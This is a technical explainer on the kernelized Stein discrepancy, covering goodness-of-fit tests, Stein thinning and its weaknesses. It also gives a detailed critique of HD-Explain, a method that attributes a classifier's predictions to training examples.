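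Dividing by $k(i,i)$ does have the advantage that, for one test point, the length of a training gradient has no effect on the first pick. The SBQ objective then ranks examples by their squared cosine similarity under the Fisher kernel. Hanawa and colleagues tested the Fisher kernel as a plain inner product, without SBQ, along with 13 other similarity measures. They checked how often the top training example belonged to the class that the model had predicted. The Fisher kernel came last, at 22.6 percent on average, while the cosine similarity of gradients reached 99.6 percent. They traced the failure to a few training examples with extremely long gradients, which ranked first for many different test points. This is evidence against ranking examples by the raw Fisher kernel, but not necessarily against the algorithm of Khanna and colleagues.

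## Kernelized Stein discrepancy for testing fit and selecting samples

The MMD compares two samples, so using it to check data against a model requires drawing samples from the model, which can be the hardest part. Many models specify a density only up to a constant, $p(x) = g(x)/Z$, where $g$ is a formula and $Z$ is the number that makes the total probability equal 1. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with observed and hidden variables, $Z$ is a sum over all settings of the hidden variables. Ten binary hidden variables have 1,024 settings, and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. Sampling from such a model usually requires *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), a long sequence of random steps whose positions only gradually come to follow the model's distribution.

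The *kernelized Stein discrepancy* (KSD) measures how badly a sample fits a model without using the normalizing constant $Z$ or any samples from the model. It needs only the model's *score function*, $s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$. Since $\log p(x) = \log g(x) - \log Z$ and $\log Z$ doesn't depend on $x$, the score doesn't depend on $Z$. For example, the density proportional to $\exp(-x^4)$ has the score $-4x^3$, which can be computed without knowing the density's normalizing constant. The score is a gradient with respect to the data point, whereas influence functions and the Fisher kernel use gradients with respect to the parameters.

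### Stein's identity

Suppose $x$ is a single number drawn from $p$, and $f$ is a smooth function that doesn't grow too fast. Stein's identity is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[s(x) f(x) + f'(x)\big] = 0.$$

The proof is an integration by parts:

1. The score is $p'/p$, so the average on the left is the integral of $p'(x) f(x) + p(x) f'(x)$.
2. This is the derivative of the product $p(x) f(x)$.
3. The integral is therefore the difference between the values of $p(x) f(x)$ at the two ends of the line, and both are zero because the density vanishes there.

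For a standard normal distribution the score is $-x$, so the average of $f'(x) - x f(x)$ is zero. With $f(x) = 1$ this means the mean is 0, and with $f(x) = x$ it means the average of $x^2$ is 1. The sample 2, 4 violates both conditions, giving averages of −3 and −9. The sample −1, 1 satisfies both, but $f(x) = x^3$ gives it an average of 2, because two points can't match a normal distribution in every respect. Each choice of $f$ is one check on the sample, and the KSD is based on the check that the sample fails worst.

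### The Stein kernel

Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, and Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016), in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*, independently found a way to calculate the worst violation exactly. As with the MMD, they limit $f$ to the unit ball of a kernel $k$ with feature map $\phi$:

1. Each allowed function is $f(x) = \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle$, with weights $w$ of length at most 1. Its derivative is $\langle w, \phi'(x) \rangle$.
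2. The expression in Stein's identity is therefore $\langle w, s(x)\phi(x) + \phi'(x) \rangle$. Its average over the data distribution $q$ is $\langle w, \mu \rangle$, where $\mu$ is the average of $s(x)\phi(x) + \phi'(x)$.
3. The largest possible average is again the length of $\mu$, and its square is $\mathbb{E}_q\,k_p(x,y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from $q$ and

$$k_p(x,y) = s(x)s(y)k(x,y) + s(x)\,\partial_y k(x,y) + s(y)\,\partial_x k(x,y) + \partial_x \partial_y k(x,y).$$

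The function $k_p$ is the *Stein kernel*, and its average over pairs is the KSD. Some papers define the KSD as the square root of this average, which ranks samples the same way. In several dimensions, inner products replace the ordinary products, and the last term becomes a sum over coordinates.

By Stein's identity, the average of $k_p(x,y)$ over draws $x$ from the model is zero for every fixed $y$. With the Stein kernel, both terms of the squared MMD that involve the model are therefore zero, and only the average over pairs of data points is left. So the KSD is a squared MMD with a kernel that makes sampling from the model unnecessary.

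For the standard normal and $k(x,y) = \exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, the four terms combine into

$$k_p(x,y) = \big(xy + 1 - 2(x-y)^2\big)\exp\!\big(-(x-y)^2/2\big).$$

For the sample −1, 1, each point paired with itself gives 2, and the two points paired with each other give $-8e^{-2} = -1.08$, so the average over all four ordered pairs is 0.46. For the sample 2, 4, the points paired with themselves give 5 and 17, and paired with each other they give 0.14, so the average is 5.57. For $n$ draws from the standard normal, the expected average is $2/n$, which comes entirely from the points paired with themselves. This is 1 for two draws, so −1, 1 fits better than a typical pair and 2, 4 fits much worse.

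Liu and colleagues also show that the KSD compares score functions. If $d(x)$ is the model's score minus the data distribution's score, the KSD is the average of $d(x)\,k(x,y)\,d(y)$. For a standard normal model and data from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1, $d(x)$ is −3 everywhere, and the KSD is 9 times the average kernel value of 0.577, or 5.2. Under mild conditions, the KSD is zero only if the two scores agree everywhere, and the densities are therefore the same.

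### Testing whether a sample fits

Like the MMD test, a test based on the KSD needs a threshold. The version by Chwialkowski and colleagues works as follows:

1. Compute the average of $k_p$ over all pairs of sample points.
2. Give each point a random sign, multiply each $k_p(x_i, x_j)$ by the signs of both points, and average again.
3. Repeat the second step many times. If the original average exceeds 95 percent of the results, reject the model.

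If the model is right, the values for different points are as likely to reinforce each other as to cancel, so random signs change little on average. If the model is wrong, the values mostly reinforce each other, and random signs break this pattern. Liu and colleagues remove the bias of $2/n$ by leaving out each point's pairing with itself, and they use random weights from resampling instead of signs.

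The test needs at least six points to reject at the 5 percent level. For the sample 2, 4, the average is 5.57 if the signs agree and 5.43 if they differ. Half of all sign patterns therefore give the original value, and the test can't reject even though the fit is very poor. Flipping every sign leaves the average unchanged, so with $n$ points the smallest possible proportion of patterns that reach the original value is 2 in $2^n$, which is 6 percent for five points and 3 percent for six.

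A rejection means the model would rarely produce a sample with a KSD this large. It doesn't show what is wrong with the model, and a failure to reject may only mean the sample was small. The threshold also assumes independent points. Successive MCMC states are correlated, so the threshold is too low if the signs are drawn independently, and the test rejects samples that are fine. Chwialkowski and colleagues make the signs change less often from one state to the next, and they recommend dropping states until the correlation between neighbours is below 0.5.

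Liu and colleagues tested the method on a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 observed and 10 hidden variables, small enough to calculate everything by brute force for comparison. They used each test to decide whether 100 points came from the model or from a copy with noise added to its parameters. Only a likelihood ratio test that used the exact densities of both models did better than the KSD test. An MMD test on MCMC samples from the model failed completely, because those samples didn't represent the model well. The MMD test could come close to the KSD test only with enough exact samples. A faster version of the KSD test, which uses each point in only one pair, did much worse.

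Researchers also use the KSD to compare samplers. In *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, Gorham and Mackey (2017) tuned an approximate MCMC method that saves time by using only part of the data. The crudest setting they tried scored best on effective sample size, a standard measure of sample quality, although its samples were much too spread out. A middle setting scored best on the KSD, and its samples looked most like the target. Effective sample size measures how correlated the samples are, so it can't detect that they follow the wrong distribution.

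### When the model was fitted to the same data

The 2016 tests assume a model fixed in advance. In practice, people usually fit the model's parameters to the same sample they then test. Fitting a normal distribution to the sample 2, 4 gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and the KSD falls from 5.57 to 0.46, the same as for −1, 1 under the standard normal. A threshold that ignores the fitting is therefore wrong. The usual remedy is to draw many new samples from the fitted model and refit it to each, which brings back the computation that the KSD was supposed to avoid.

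Huang and Niu (2025), in *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy*, solve this with influence functions. They estimate how much each observation moved the fitted parameters and use that to correct its contribution to the bootstrap. This requires a single fit and no samples from the model. In their simulations, the test had competitive or higher power (the probability of rejecting a wrong model) and needed orders of magnitude less computation than existing approaches. Their theory requires the error in the fitted parameters to be close to an average of separate contributions from the observations. This holds for standard statistical estimators, but probably not for a deep network with more parameters than training examples.

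### Discrete data and conditional models

The score function is a derivative, and data such as class labels or words have none. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimax Lower Bound of Kernel Stein Discrepancy Estimation*, list a 2018 version by Yang and colleagues among the extensions to other kinds of data. The general idea is to replace the derivative with a difference between neighbouring values. For a variable that is 0 or 1, let $\bar{x}$ be the other value. The discrete counterpart of the score is $1 - p(\bar{x})/p(x)$, and the counterpart of Stein's identity is

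$$\mathbb{E}_p\Big[f(\bar{x}) - \frac{p(\bar{x})}{p(x)} f(x)\Big] = 0.$$

If $p(1) = 0.8$, the expression in brackets is $f(1) - 4f(0)$ at 0 and $f(0) - \tfrac14 f(1)$ at 1. Weighting these values by their probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, and adding them gives zero for any $f$. The constant $Z$ cancels here too, because the formula contains only ratios of probabilities. *A kernel Stein test of goodness of fit for sequential models* (2022) extends the test to sequences of varying length.

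Classifiers raise another problem because they give the probability of each label for a given photograph, $p(y \mid x)$, but no density for the photographs themselves. In 2020, Jitkrittum and colleagues developed a version for conditional models that doesn't require the density of the inputs. If the model is right, Stein's identity holds for the outputs at each input separately. The test can therefore multiply a Stein kernel, built from the score of $y$ given $x$, by an ordinary kernel on the inputs, so that it mainly compares the outputs of similar inputs.

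Chwialkowski and colleagues used the KSD to test a regression model's predictions. They fitted the model, which assumed normally distributed noise, to 361 points from a solar dataset and tested it on the other 41, each of which had its own predicted distribution. The KSD was unusually high, which correctly indicated that the noise wasn't normal. Over 100 random splits of the data, the test's results were similar to those of an MMD test that needed 10,000 samples from the fitted model.

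A test of this kind checks a classifier's label probabilities. It doesn't provide a Stein kernel between photographs, because that would require a score function for the photographs, and so an assumption about their density.

### Stein thinning

The KSD can also choose a small sample that represents a distribution. The best-known method is Stein thinning, by Riabiz, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thinning of MCMC Output*. It starts with $n$ candidate points and adds one at a time, each time choosing the candidate $x$ that minimises

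$$k_p(x,x) + 2\sum_{j} k_p(x_j, x),$$

where the sum is over the points already chosen. This is the amount that $x$ would add to the total of the Stein kernel over all pairs, so each step makes the KSD of the chosen set as small as possible. The first term is large for points with a large score, which are usually far from the bulk of the distribution. The second is large for points close to those already chosen.

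Suppose the target is the standard normal, the kernel is the same as before, and the candidates are −1, 0, 0.2, 1.5 and 4.

| Candidate | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | **0.79** | 4.79 |
| 0 | **1.00** | 3.00 | 1.79 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 2.84 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.98 | **−0.16** |
| 4 | 17.00 | 16.98 | 16.98 |

The method picks 0, then −1, then 1.5, and the KSD falls from 1 to 0.45 to 0.18. It skips 0.2, which was almost as good as 0 at the first step but is nearly the same point. It may still choose the same candidate twice if none of the others would help.

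Stein thinning chooses points in much the same way as the greedy search for the smallest MMD, but that search needed the average similarity of each candidate to the full dataset. Stein thinning needs only the score, the gradient of $\log p$, at each candidate, so the candidates don't have to be a good sample. This makes it well suited to MCMC, whose early states often come from the wrong region. Practitioners usually discard those states and keep every tenth or hundredth of the rest. According to *Post-Processing of MCMC* (2021), the main computational requirement of Stein discrepancies is computing the score along the chain.

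Riabiz and colleagues developed Stein thinning for a model of calcium signalling in the heart with 38 unknown parameters. Each parameter setting the method selects goes into a computationally demanding simulation of the whole heart, so a few good settings are more useful than millions of mediocre ones. In a smaller test with four parameters, they ran chains of two million states. By one standard diagnostic, the early phase never ended, so the usual practice of discarding that phase would have kept nothing. Another diagnostic typically led to discarding about half the states. Stein thinning generally gave more accurate estimates of the average parameters than the alternatives.

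Riabiz and colleagues prove that the KSD of $m$ chosen points exceeds that of the best weighted combination of all candidates by at most $\frac{1+\log m}{m}$ times the largest value of $k_p(x,x)$. This guarantees that the method eventually works, but the bound can be very loose. In the example, the outlier at 4 raises the bound to almost 12, although the KSD reached was 0.18. The chain can follow a somewhat wrong distribution, as long as it visits every region where the target has substantial probability.

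### Wrong proportions and empty valleys

The score function omits the constant $Z$, and it also contains almost no information about how much probability each of several distant clusters has. This is because the score depends only on the relative slope of the density, and near one cluster the others barely affect that slope. For example, in a mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, the score at $x = -2$ is about −1 whether the left cluster has 20 or 50 percent of the probability, and the two values differ by only 0.0001. The weights noticeably affect the score only in the gap between the clusters, where there are hardly any points.

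Bénard, Staber and Da Veiga (2023), in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning*, measured the effect on a two-dimensional distribution with 20 percent of its probability in the left cluster. They drew 3,000 points from it and used Stein thinning to choose 300. On average, 53 percent of the chosen points were in the left cluster, compared with about 20 percent of the original 3,000.

They also explain why the result is close to half. The kernel between distant clusters is almost zero, so if a share $w$ of the chosen points is on the left, the KSD is roughly $w^2 A + (1-w)^2 B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the values for each cluster alone. If the clusters have similar shapes, $A$ and $B$ are about equal, and the minimum is at $w = \tfrac12$ whatever the true proportions are. In an illustration by Riabiz and colleagues, a chain had spent too long in one of two clusters, and Stein thinning chose about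 the same number of points from each. This is weak evidence that the method had corrected the chain, since it tends to split points evenly between well-separated clusters anyway.

Another fault comes from $k_p(x,x)$, which with the kernel used here is the squared score plus 1. The score is zero both at a peak of the density and at the bottom of a valley. For two equal clusters centred at −2 and 2, $k_p(x,x)$ is 1 at the point 0, in the valley, and 2 at the point 3, although the density is more than twice as high at 3. Bénard and colleagues found that Stein thinning chose many points along the valley between two such clusters. They prove that a small set of points all in a valley can have a lower KSD than the same number of draws from the density. The problem shrinks as the set grows, but for a set of any size, clusters that are far enough apart will cause it.

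Their remedy adds two terms to the greedy step. One rewards points with high density, which doesn't require $Z$ because $Z$ is the same for every candidate. The other penalises points where the log density curves upwards, as it does in a valley. This removed the points in the valley, but the share of points in the left cluster fell from 53 percent to 11 percent, below the correct 20 percent. Users can't easily tune the strength of the first term, because they have no independent measure of how good the chosen sample is.

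### The kernel and the number of dimensions

The discrepancy can also fail because of the kernel. Gorham and Mackey proved that with the RBF kernel and three or more dimensions, the KSD can shrink to zero for samples that get ever further from the target. For a standard normal target, they place $n$ points in a ball that grows with $n$, far enough apart that $k_p(x,y)$ is nearly zero for every pair of different points. With the kernel used here, each point paired with itself contributes its squared distance from the centre plus the number of dimensions $d$. Apart from a logarithmic factor, these contributions grow like $n^{2/d}$. There are $n$ of them among $n^2$ pairs, so the average behaves like $n^{2/d - 1}$, which goes to zero when $d$ is 3 or more. The random signs in the test don't help, because they only affect pairs of different points.

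The *inverse multiquadric* kernel, $(1 + \lVert x-y \rVert^2)^{-1/2}$, decreases much more slowly. At a distance of 10 it is still 0.1, while the RBF kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y \rVert^2/2)$ is about $10^{-22}$. Gorham and Mackey proved that with this kernel the KSD goes to zero only if the sample converges to the target, provided that the target's score pulls distant points back towards the centre strongly enough. Heavy-tailed targets with a bounded score don't meet this condition. Stein thinning normally uses the inverse multiquadric kernel.

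The choice makes a large difference in practice. Gorham and Mackey repeated an experiment by Chwialkowski and colleagues. They drew 500 points from a standard normal and shifted one coordinate of each point by a random amount between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each test correctly rejected the standard normal.

| Dimensions | RBF kernel | Inverse multiquadric kernel | Classical normality test |
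|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

Two draws from a standard normal in 25 dimensions are typically about 7 apart. At that distance an RBF kernel of fixed width is practically zero, so most pairs of points contribute almost nothing to the test. Many users reduce this problem by setting the width to the median distance between points. But even a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and perfect results in 25 dimensions are weak evidence that the test works in 3,072.

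The inverse multiquadric kernel doesn't make the KSD reliably sensitive to wrong proportions either. Gorham and Mackey's theorem covers mixtures of normal distributions with a common covariance, so for these targets, a sample with the wrong proportions must have a KSD above zero in the limit. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the KSD will be far above zero, and Bénard and colleagues used this kernel when they got a proportion of 53 percent instead of 20 percent. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) likewise concludes from theory and a mixture example that the KSD may give only loose control in unfavourable settings.

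Better estimators won't remove the need for large samples. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method can estimate the square root of the average from $n$ points with an error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Existing estimators already achieve this rate, at which halving the error takes four times as many points. For the RBF kernel, their bound also indicates that the difficulty may grow exponentially with dimension. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) proves corresponding limits for the MMD on general spaces, including for unbounded kernels, which Stein kernels almost always are. In the example with the standard normal, $k_p(x,x)$ is $x^2 + 1$, so a single extreme point can dominate the average.

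## Explaining one prediction with the Stein kernel

The Stein kernel measures how similar two data points are under a given model, so it looks well suited to finding the training examples behind a prediction. But the kernel requires a score function, and a classifier has none for photographs because it doesn't model their density. Sarvmaili and colleagues work around this with two simplifications in their method, HD-Explain (Highly-precise and Data-centric Explanation).

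HD-Explain works as follows:

1. Attach the model's predicted label to the test point, as a list with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. Training examples keep their own labels.
2. Compute the score function for the test point and for every training example.
3. Compute the Stein kernel between the test point and each training example.
4. Return the $k$ training examples with the largest values.

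If $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $f(x)_y$ is the probability of label $y$, the score function is

$$s(x,y) = \big[\,\nabla_x \log f(x)_y \;\Vert\; \log f(x)\,\big],$$

where $\Vert$ joins two lists into one. The first part describes how the log probability of the label would respond to a small change in each pixel. The second part is the log probability of every class.

A training example's score doesn't depend on the test point, so it can be calculated once and stored. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the score has 3,082 numbers, one for each of the 3,072 pixel values and 10 classes. A full gradient for ResNet-18 has about 11 million. For 50,000 training photographs, storing the scores takes roughly 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 terabytes for the gradients. HD-Explain also explains the original network without refitting any layer or using the training run.

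HD-Explain's storage advantage is smaller over methods that compress their gradients. TRAK's projected gradients, for example, have a few thousand numbers each, about as many as HD-Explain stores for smaller inputs. HD-Explain needs about 49,000 for a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels.

A variant called HD-Explain* replaces the pixels with the features that enter the network's last layer and treats that layer as the whole model. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it stores 522 numbers per example.

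### Four terms in one number

Let $a$ and $b$ be two data points, each with its pixels and label joined into one list of length $D$. With the RBF kernel, the Stein kernel is

$$k(a,b)\Big[\,2\gamma D - 4\gamma^2 \lVert a-b \rVert^2 + s(a)^\top s(b) + 2\gamma\,(a-b)^\top\big(s(a)-s(b)\big)\Big].$$

The first two parts in the brackets come from a single term of the general formula, the one with both derivatives on the kernel. This term depends only on the raw data and the labels, and it favours points that are close together. In their appendix, Sarvmaili and colleagues give it as $2\gamma D\,k(a,b)$, omitting the part with the squared distance. With that part included, the term falls faster with distance and eventually turns negative, so the method favours near points more strongly than they describe. The omission is in their explanation of why the method works and doesn't imply a mistake in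 their software.

The product $s(a)^\top s(b)$ is the model's main contribution to the kernel. It is large when the network's output responds to the same pixels at both points and the network gives both points similar log probabilities.

The last part combines the remaining two terms. It measures how much the score changes between the training example and the test point, along the line that connects them. Sarvmaili and colleagues conjecture that it reflects how the prediction would change if the training example were closer to the test point. This conjecture goes beyond what the algebra shows, because the calculation doesn't move any example or retrain the model on a changed dataset.

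A small classifier shows how the terms combine. It has one feature $x$ and gives "deer" the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, with $\theta = 1$ after training, and "antelope" the rest. The test point is $x = 2$, where the probability of "deer" is 0.88. With $\gamma = 0.5$, four possible training examples get these values:

| Training example | Raw similarity | Product of scores | Change in score | Stein kernel | Product of parameter gradients |
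|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=2$, deer | 3.00 | 4.55 | 0 | 7.55 | 0.06 |
| $x=3$, deer | 1.21 | 3.94 | −0.04 | 5.11 | 0.03 |
| $x=2$, antelope | 0.37 | 1.63 | 0 | 2.00 | −0.42 |
| $x=0$, deer | −0.14 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0 |

The third example is a copy of the test point with the opposite label. It is an opposing example because a training step on it would lower the probability of "deer" at the test point, and the product of parameter gradients in the last column is correctly negative. But the Stein kernel gives this example a clearly positive value, well above the value for the genuine deer at $x = 0$. The sign of an HD-Explain value therefore doesn't separate supporting from opposing examples.

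Most of the 2.00 comes from the log probabilities, which are the same for both copies because they don't depend on the label. In the derivation the score contains $\log f(x)$, but in the appendix the comparison of predictions is $f(x_a)^\top f(x_b)$, a product of plain probabilities, which behaves very differently.

Suppose the network gives a test photograph a probability of 0.991 for "deer" and 0.001 for each of the other nine classes. The table compares this photograph with three training photographs.

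| Training photograph | Product of probabilities | Product of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| deer, equally confident | 0.98 | 429 |
| antelope, equally confident | 0.002 | 382 |
| antelope, with one in a million for each other class | 0.001 | 764 |

Plain probabilities separate the classes almost perfectly. Log probabilities are dominated by the classes to which the network gives almost no probability, and two photographs of different animals still share eight of these. An antelope classified with extremely high confidence can therefore outrank a deer. The labels also enter the distance in $k(a,b)$, but this counteracts the problem only slightly. Different labels add 2 to the squared distance, while the squared distance between two unrelated CIFAR-10 photographs is about 6,000 if each pixel value has a standard deviation of 1.

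The input gradients should distinguish classes better, but they nearly vanish when the network is confident. In the small classifier, the gradient of the log probability of "deer" is one minus its probability, so it is 0.12 at the test point and 0.001 at a point where the network assigns "deer" a probability of 99.9 percent. For confident predictions on well-fitted examples, the kernel value therefore depends mostly on raw similarity and log probabilities.

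### Does training a classifier minimise the discrepancy?

Sarvmaili and colleagues justify the method by arguing that maximum-likelihood training leads to the smallest kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) between the model and its training data. The KSD is an average of the Stein kernel over pairs of training examples, so the kernel captures a relationship between the trained model and each pair. Training examples with a large kernel value at the test point then support the prediction most.

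The argument starts from the standard fact that maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. To link this to the KSD, Sarvmaili and colleagues cite an identity from Liu and Wang's *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016), which states that the KL divergence falls at a rate equal to the KSD.

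But Liu and Wang's paper is about sampling. They hold the model fixed and move each sample point by $\epsilon$ times a direction chosen to improve the fit. The rate in the identity is with respect to this $\epsilon$. Sarvmaili and colleagues describe $\epsilon$ as the step size of gradient descent, but training changes the parameters and keeps the data fixed, so the identity doesn't apply. The identity also gives only the rate at which the KL divergence falls at one moment, and doesn't state that the KSD falls with it.

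Fitting a model by minimising a Stein discrepancy is a separate method, which Barp, Briol and colleagues (2019) developed in *Minimum Stein Discrepancy Estimators* for models whose likelihood is too hard to compute. It can give a different answer from maximum likelihood. For the earlier numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, maximum likelihood gives the average, 4. Minimising the KSD with the kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$ gives 3.19, because it weights each number by its average similarity to the data, and 10 is far from the others. Barp and colleagues leave out each point's pairing with itself, which gives 10 almost no weight and moves the best fit to 2.

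This robustness is one reason to use such estimators. *Minimum Kernel Discrepancy Estimators* (2022) points out that the choice of kernel can trade some efficiency for protection against a wrong model, which maximum likelihood doesn't allow. Huang and Niu also classify the two kinds of fitting separately. The two methods agree if the model can match the true distribution exactly and there are enough data. Few people would assume that a deep classifier can match it exactly, and HD-Explain's simplified score function makes this condition even harder to meet.

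Sarvmaili and colleagues also tested the KSD on 500 two-dimensional points arranged as two interlocking crescents. The KSD rose when they altered the training data, for instance by rotating it or changing its density.

This shows that the trained model fits its own data better than the altered data. Showing that training had minimised the KSD would have required holding the data fixed and varying the parameters.

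### Flat inputs and continuous labels

Sarvmaili and colleagues fill in the missing density by setting the model's distribution of photographs equal to the dataset's, which they treat as uniform. The gradient of a uniform density is zero, so the photographs contribute to the score only through the classifier.

Taken literally, a flat density makes a screen of random noise as likely as a photograph of a deer. Sarvmaili and colleagues concede that this assumption looks hasty, but defend it by arguing that explaining a prediction only involves comparing real photographs. They say the assumption is probably valid only in this context.

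To save computation, they also treat the label as a list of continuous numbers. The log density is then the sum, over classes, of each label entry times the log probability of its class. Since log probabilities are negative, this sum grows without limit as the entries become more negative, and no probability distribution has such a density. Restricting the entries to between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the proof of Stein's identity needs the density to vanish at the edges. Without the identity, a small average of the kernel no longer means that the model fits the data. The simplifications are harmless if the kernel is only used to measure similarity, but they remove the connection to goodness of fit that the argument started from.

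Rigorous alternatives exist for both simplifications. *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels* (Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf, 2020) develops a conditional test that avoids the first, and Sarvmaili and colleagues name it as their inspiration. *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Matteucci and Kalinke, 2026) extends the approach to discrete labels and proves that its discrepancy is zero only if the model's label probabilities are right for almost all inputs.

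Their kernel multiplies an ordinary kernel on the inputs by a discrete Stein kernel on the labels, and contains no gradient with respect to the input. For a single class label, it needs only the network's output probabilities, so this rigorous approach should take less computation, whereas Sarvmaili and colleagues expected it to take more.

The rigorous kernel would also change the explanations. In the small deer classifier, with a label kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, it gives the exact copy of the test point a value of 1.02 and the copy labelled "antelope" a value of −7.5. HD-Explain gave them 7.55 and 2.00. In this example, then, the rigorous kernel gives the opposing example a negative value, which HD-Explain did not. However, it compares the photographs themselves only through the ordinary kernel, so that comparison depends on whether the user applies the ordinary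 kernel to pixels or to features from the network.

Matteucci and Kalinke list HD-Explain among the successful applications of the conditional test, although HD-Explain uses a different kernel. Their experiments concern the angles of protein bonds and the ordering of six items. They didn't test either kernel for explaining predictions.

### What a large value means

Even if training did minimise the KSD, a large kernel value wouldn't necessarily mean that a training example supports the prediction. Large positive values raise the average that defines the KSD, so such pairs indicate a worse fit between model and data.

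For the standard normal distribution and the kernel used earlier, the points 3 and 4 have a Stein kernel value of 6.7, while 0 and 0.2 have a value of 0.9. The first pair has the higher value, even though its points are further apart, because both lie where the model puts little probability and on the same side of the mean. Stein thinning therefore picks candidates that have low values with the points already chosen. In Liu and Wang's sampler, part of the same expression pushes neighbouring points apart. HD-Explain instead looks for the highest values.

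A large value can still reasonably be read as a sign of similarity. The Stein kernel is an inner product of feature lists, so a large value indicates that two points have long and similar lists. If the network reacts to the same pixels in two photographs and makes the same predictions for both, it probably processes them in similar ways. Sarvmaili and colleagues take this view in their appendix, describing the aim as finding training examples that are similar to the test sample.

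On this reading, HD-Explain is a similarity method, and the theory of the KSD adds little to the case for it. Its values fit the general form of a weight times a kernel, with the same weight for every training example. Unlike representer values, they don't add up to the model's output, and they don't estimate the effect of removing an example. HD-Explain would give a labelled photograph the same value whether or not the network had trained on it. An influence function can also be computed for a photograph that wasn't in the training set, but it then estimates the effect of adding the photograph.

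The kernel values show only that training and test data resemble each other, although Sarvmaili and colleagues describe the method as retaining an "influence chain" between them.

### Finding the original of a copy

The main test used ResNet-18 on four image datasets, which were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), microscope images of ovarian cancer, and brain tumour scans. Sarvmaili and colleagues slightly altered training images and used the altered copies as test points. They reasoned that the best explanation for each copy was its original. The *hit rate* is the proportion of copies for which a method retrieved the original. They made 30 copies of each training image, for more than 300,000 runs in total.

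When the alteration was faint random noise, HD-Explain and HD-Explain* both had hit rates above 80 percent on the altered copies, while influence functions, representer points and TracIn reached at most 10 percent. The comparison used only the last layer for influence functions and TracIn, because the full versions would have taken too much computation or memory. Representer points use only that layer by design.

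This difference is very large, but the task is easy for a method that compares pixels. The noise had about a hundredth of the natural variation of each pixel. If that figure refers to the standard deviation, a noisy copy is about 140 times closer to its original than two unrelated photographs typically are to each other. A pixel search that ignores the network should find the original almost every time, and might do better than HD-Explain. Sarvmaili and colleagues show RBF search results for an example photograph in their appendix, but they didn't include RBF search in the hit-rate comparison.

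A miss by one of the other methods isn't clearly an error either. All three give little weight to an example that the network already fits well. If thousands of other deer photographs would lead to the same prediction, a method that looks for causes should rank the original low. The hit rate therefore tests whether a method finds near-copies, which a method built to measure something else may not do.

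HD-Explain* uses the same layer as the baselines and still retrieved most of the originals, so access to the whole network can't be the main reason for the advantage over the baselines. More likely, the advantage arises because the kernel gives closer examples higher scores, while the baselines multiply features by an error. Searching for the nearest neighbours in the last layer's features would have tested this directly.

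The other alteration flipped the photograph from left to right, which keeps its content but moves nearly every pixel. The networks had seen flipped images in training, and the predicted label stayed the same. HD-Explain's hit rate still dropped, while the other methods, including HD-Explain*, were less affected. Sarvmaili and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of pixel similarity. A flip should have made less difference if the ranking had mainly reflected how the network processes the two photographs.

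### Coverage, run time and kernels

*Coverage* measures how much the lists differ between test points. It is the number of distinct training examples across all the lists, divided by the lists' total length. If two test points get three examples each and the lists share one, the coverage is 5/6. The baselines had a coverage of 10 to 50 percent, and HD-Explain's was substantially higher. The baselines' low coverage confirms that they often repeat the same examples for a whole class, a complaint already made about representer points.

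High coverage is not evidence that an explanation is right. Choosing three training photographs at random from 50,000 for each of 1,000 test points would give about 97 percent coverage. Low coverage can also be correct. If four mislabelled photographs really caused all 12 of the errors in which Yeh and colleagues' network took an antelope for a deer, a faithful method would have low coverage on those 12.

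Representer points ran fastest and HD-Explain* came second, ahead of last-layer TracIn. Influence functions were slowest. The full HD-Explain was faster than influence functions on every dataset and faster than TracIn on CIFAR-10, even though it sends a gradient back through the whole network and those two methods used only one layer.

Sarvmaili and colleagues also compared three kernels. The inverse multiquadric kernel had better coverage than the RBF kernel and a higher hit rate, especially on flipped images. The flipped-image result fits the kernel's slower decline with distance, since a flipped copy is far from its original in pixels. The linear kernel $a^\top b$ had the worst hit rate but was much faster. It still beat the baselines even though it makes the first term of the Stein kernel a constant, $D$, which carries no information about similarity, so the method doesn't depend on that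 term alone. The Stein kernel still multiplies the product of scores by a product of raw pixels.

### Wrong labels and look-alikes

HD-Explain can also search for labelling errors by ranking each training example by its Stein kernel value with itself. Sarvmaili and colleagues tested this by changing the labels of 100 CIFAR-10 training images in each of 30 runs. The full method was poor at finding them, while HD-Explain* did better than the other last-layer methods. The researchers present this as a side benefit and don't claim it is practical.

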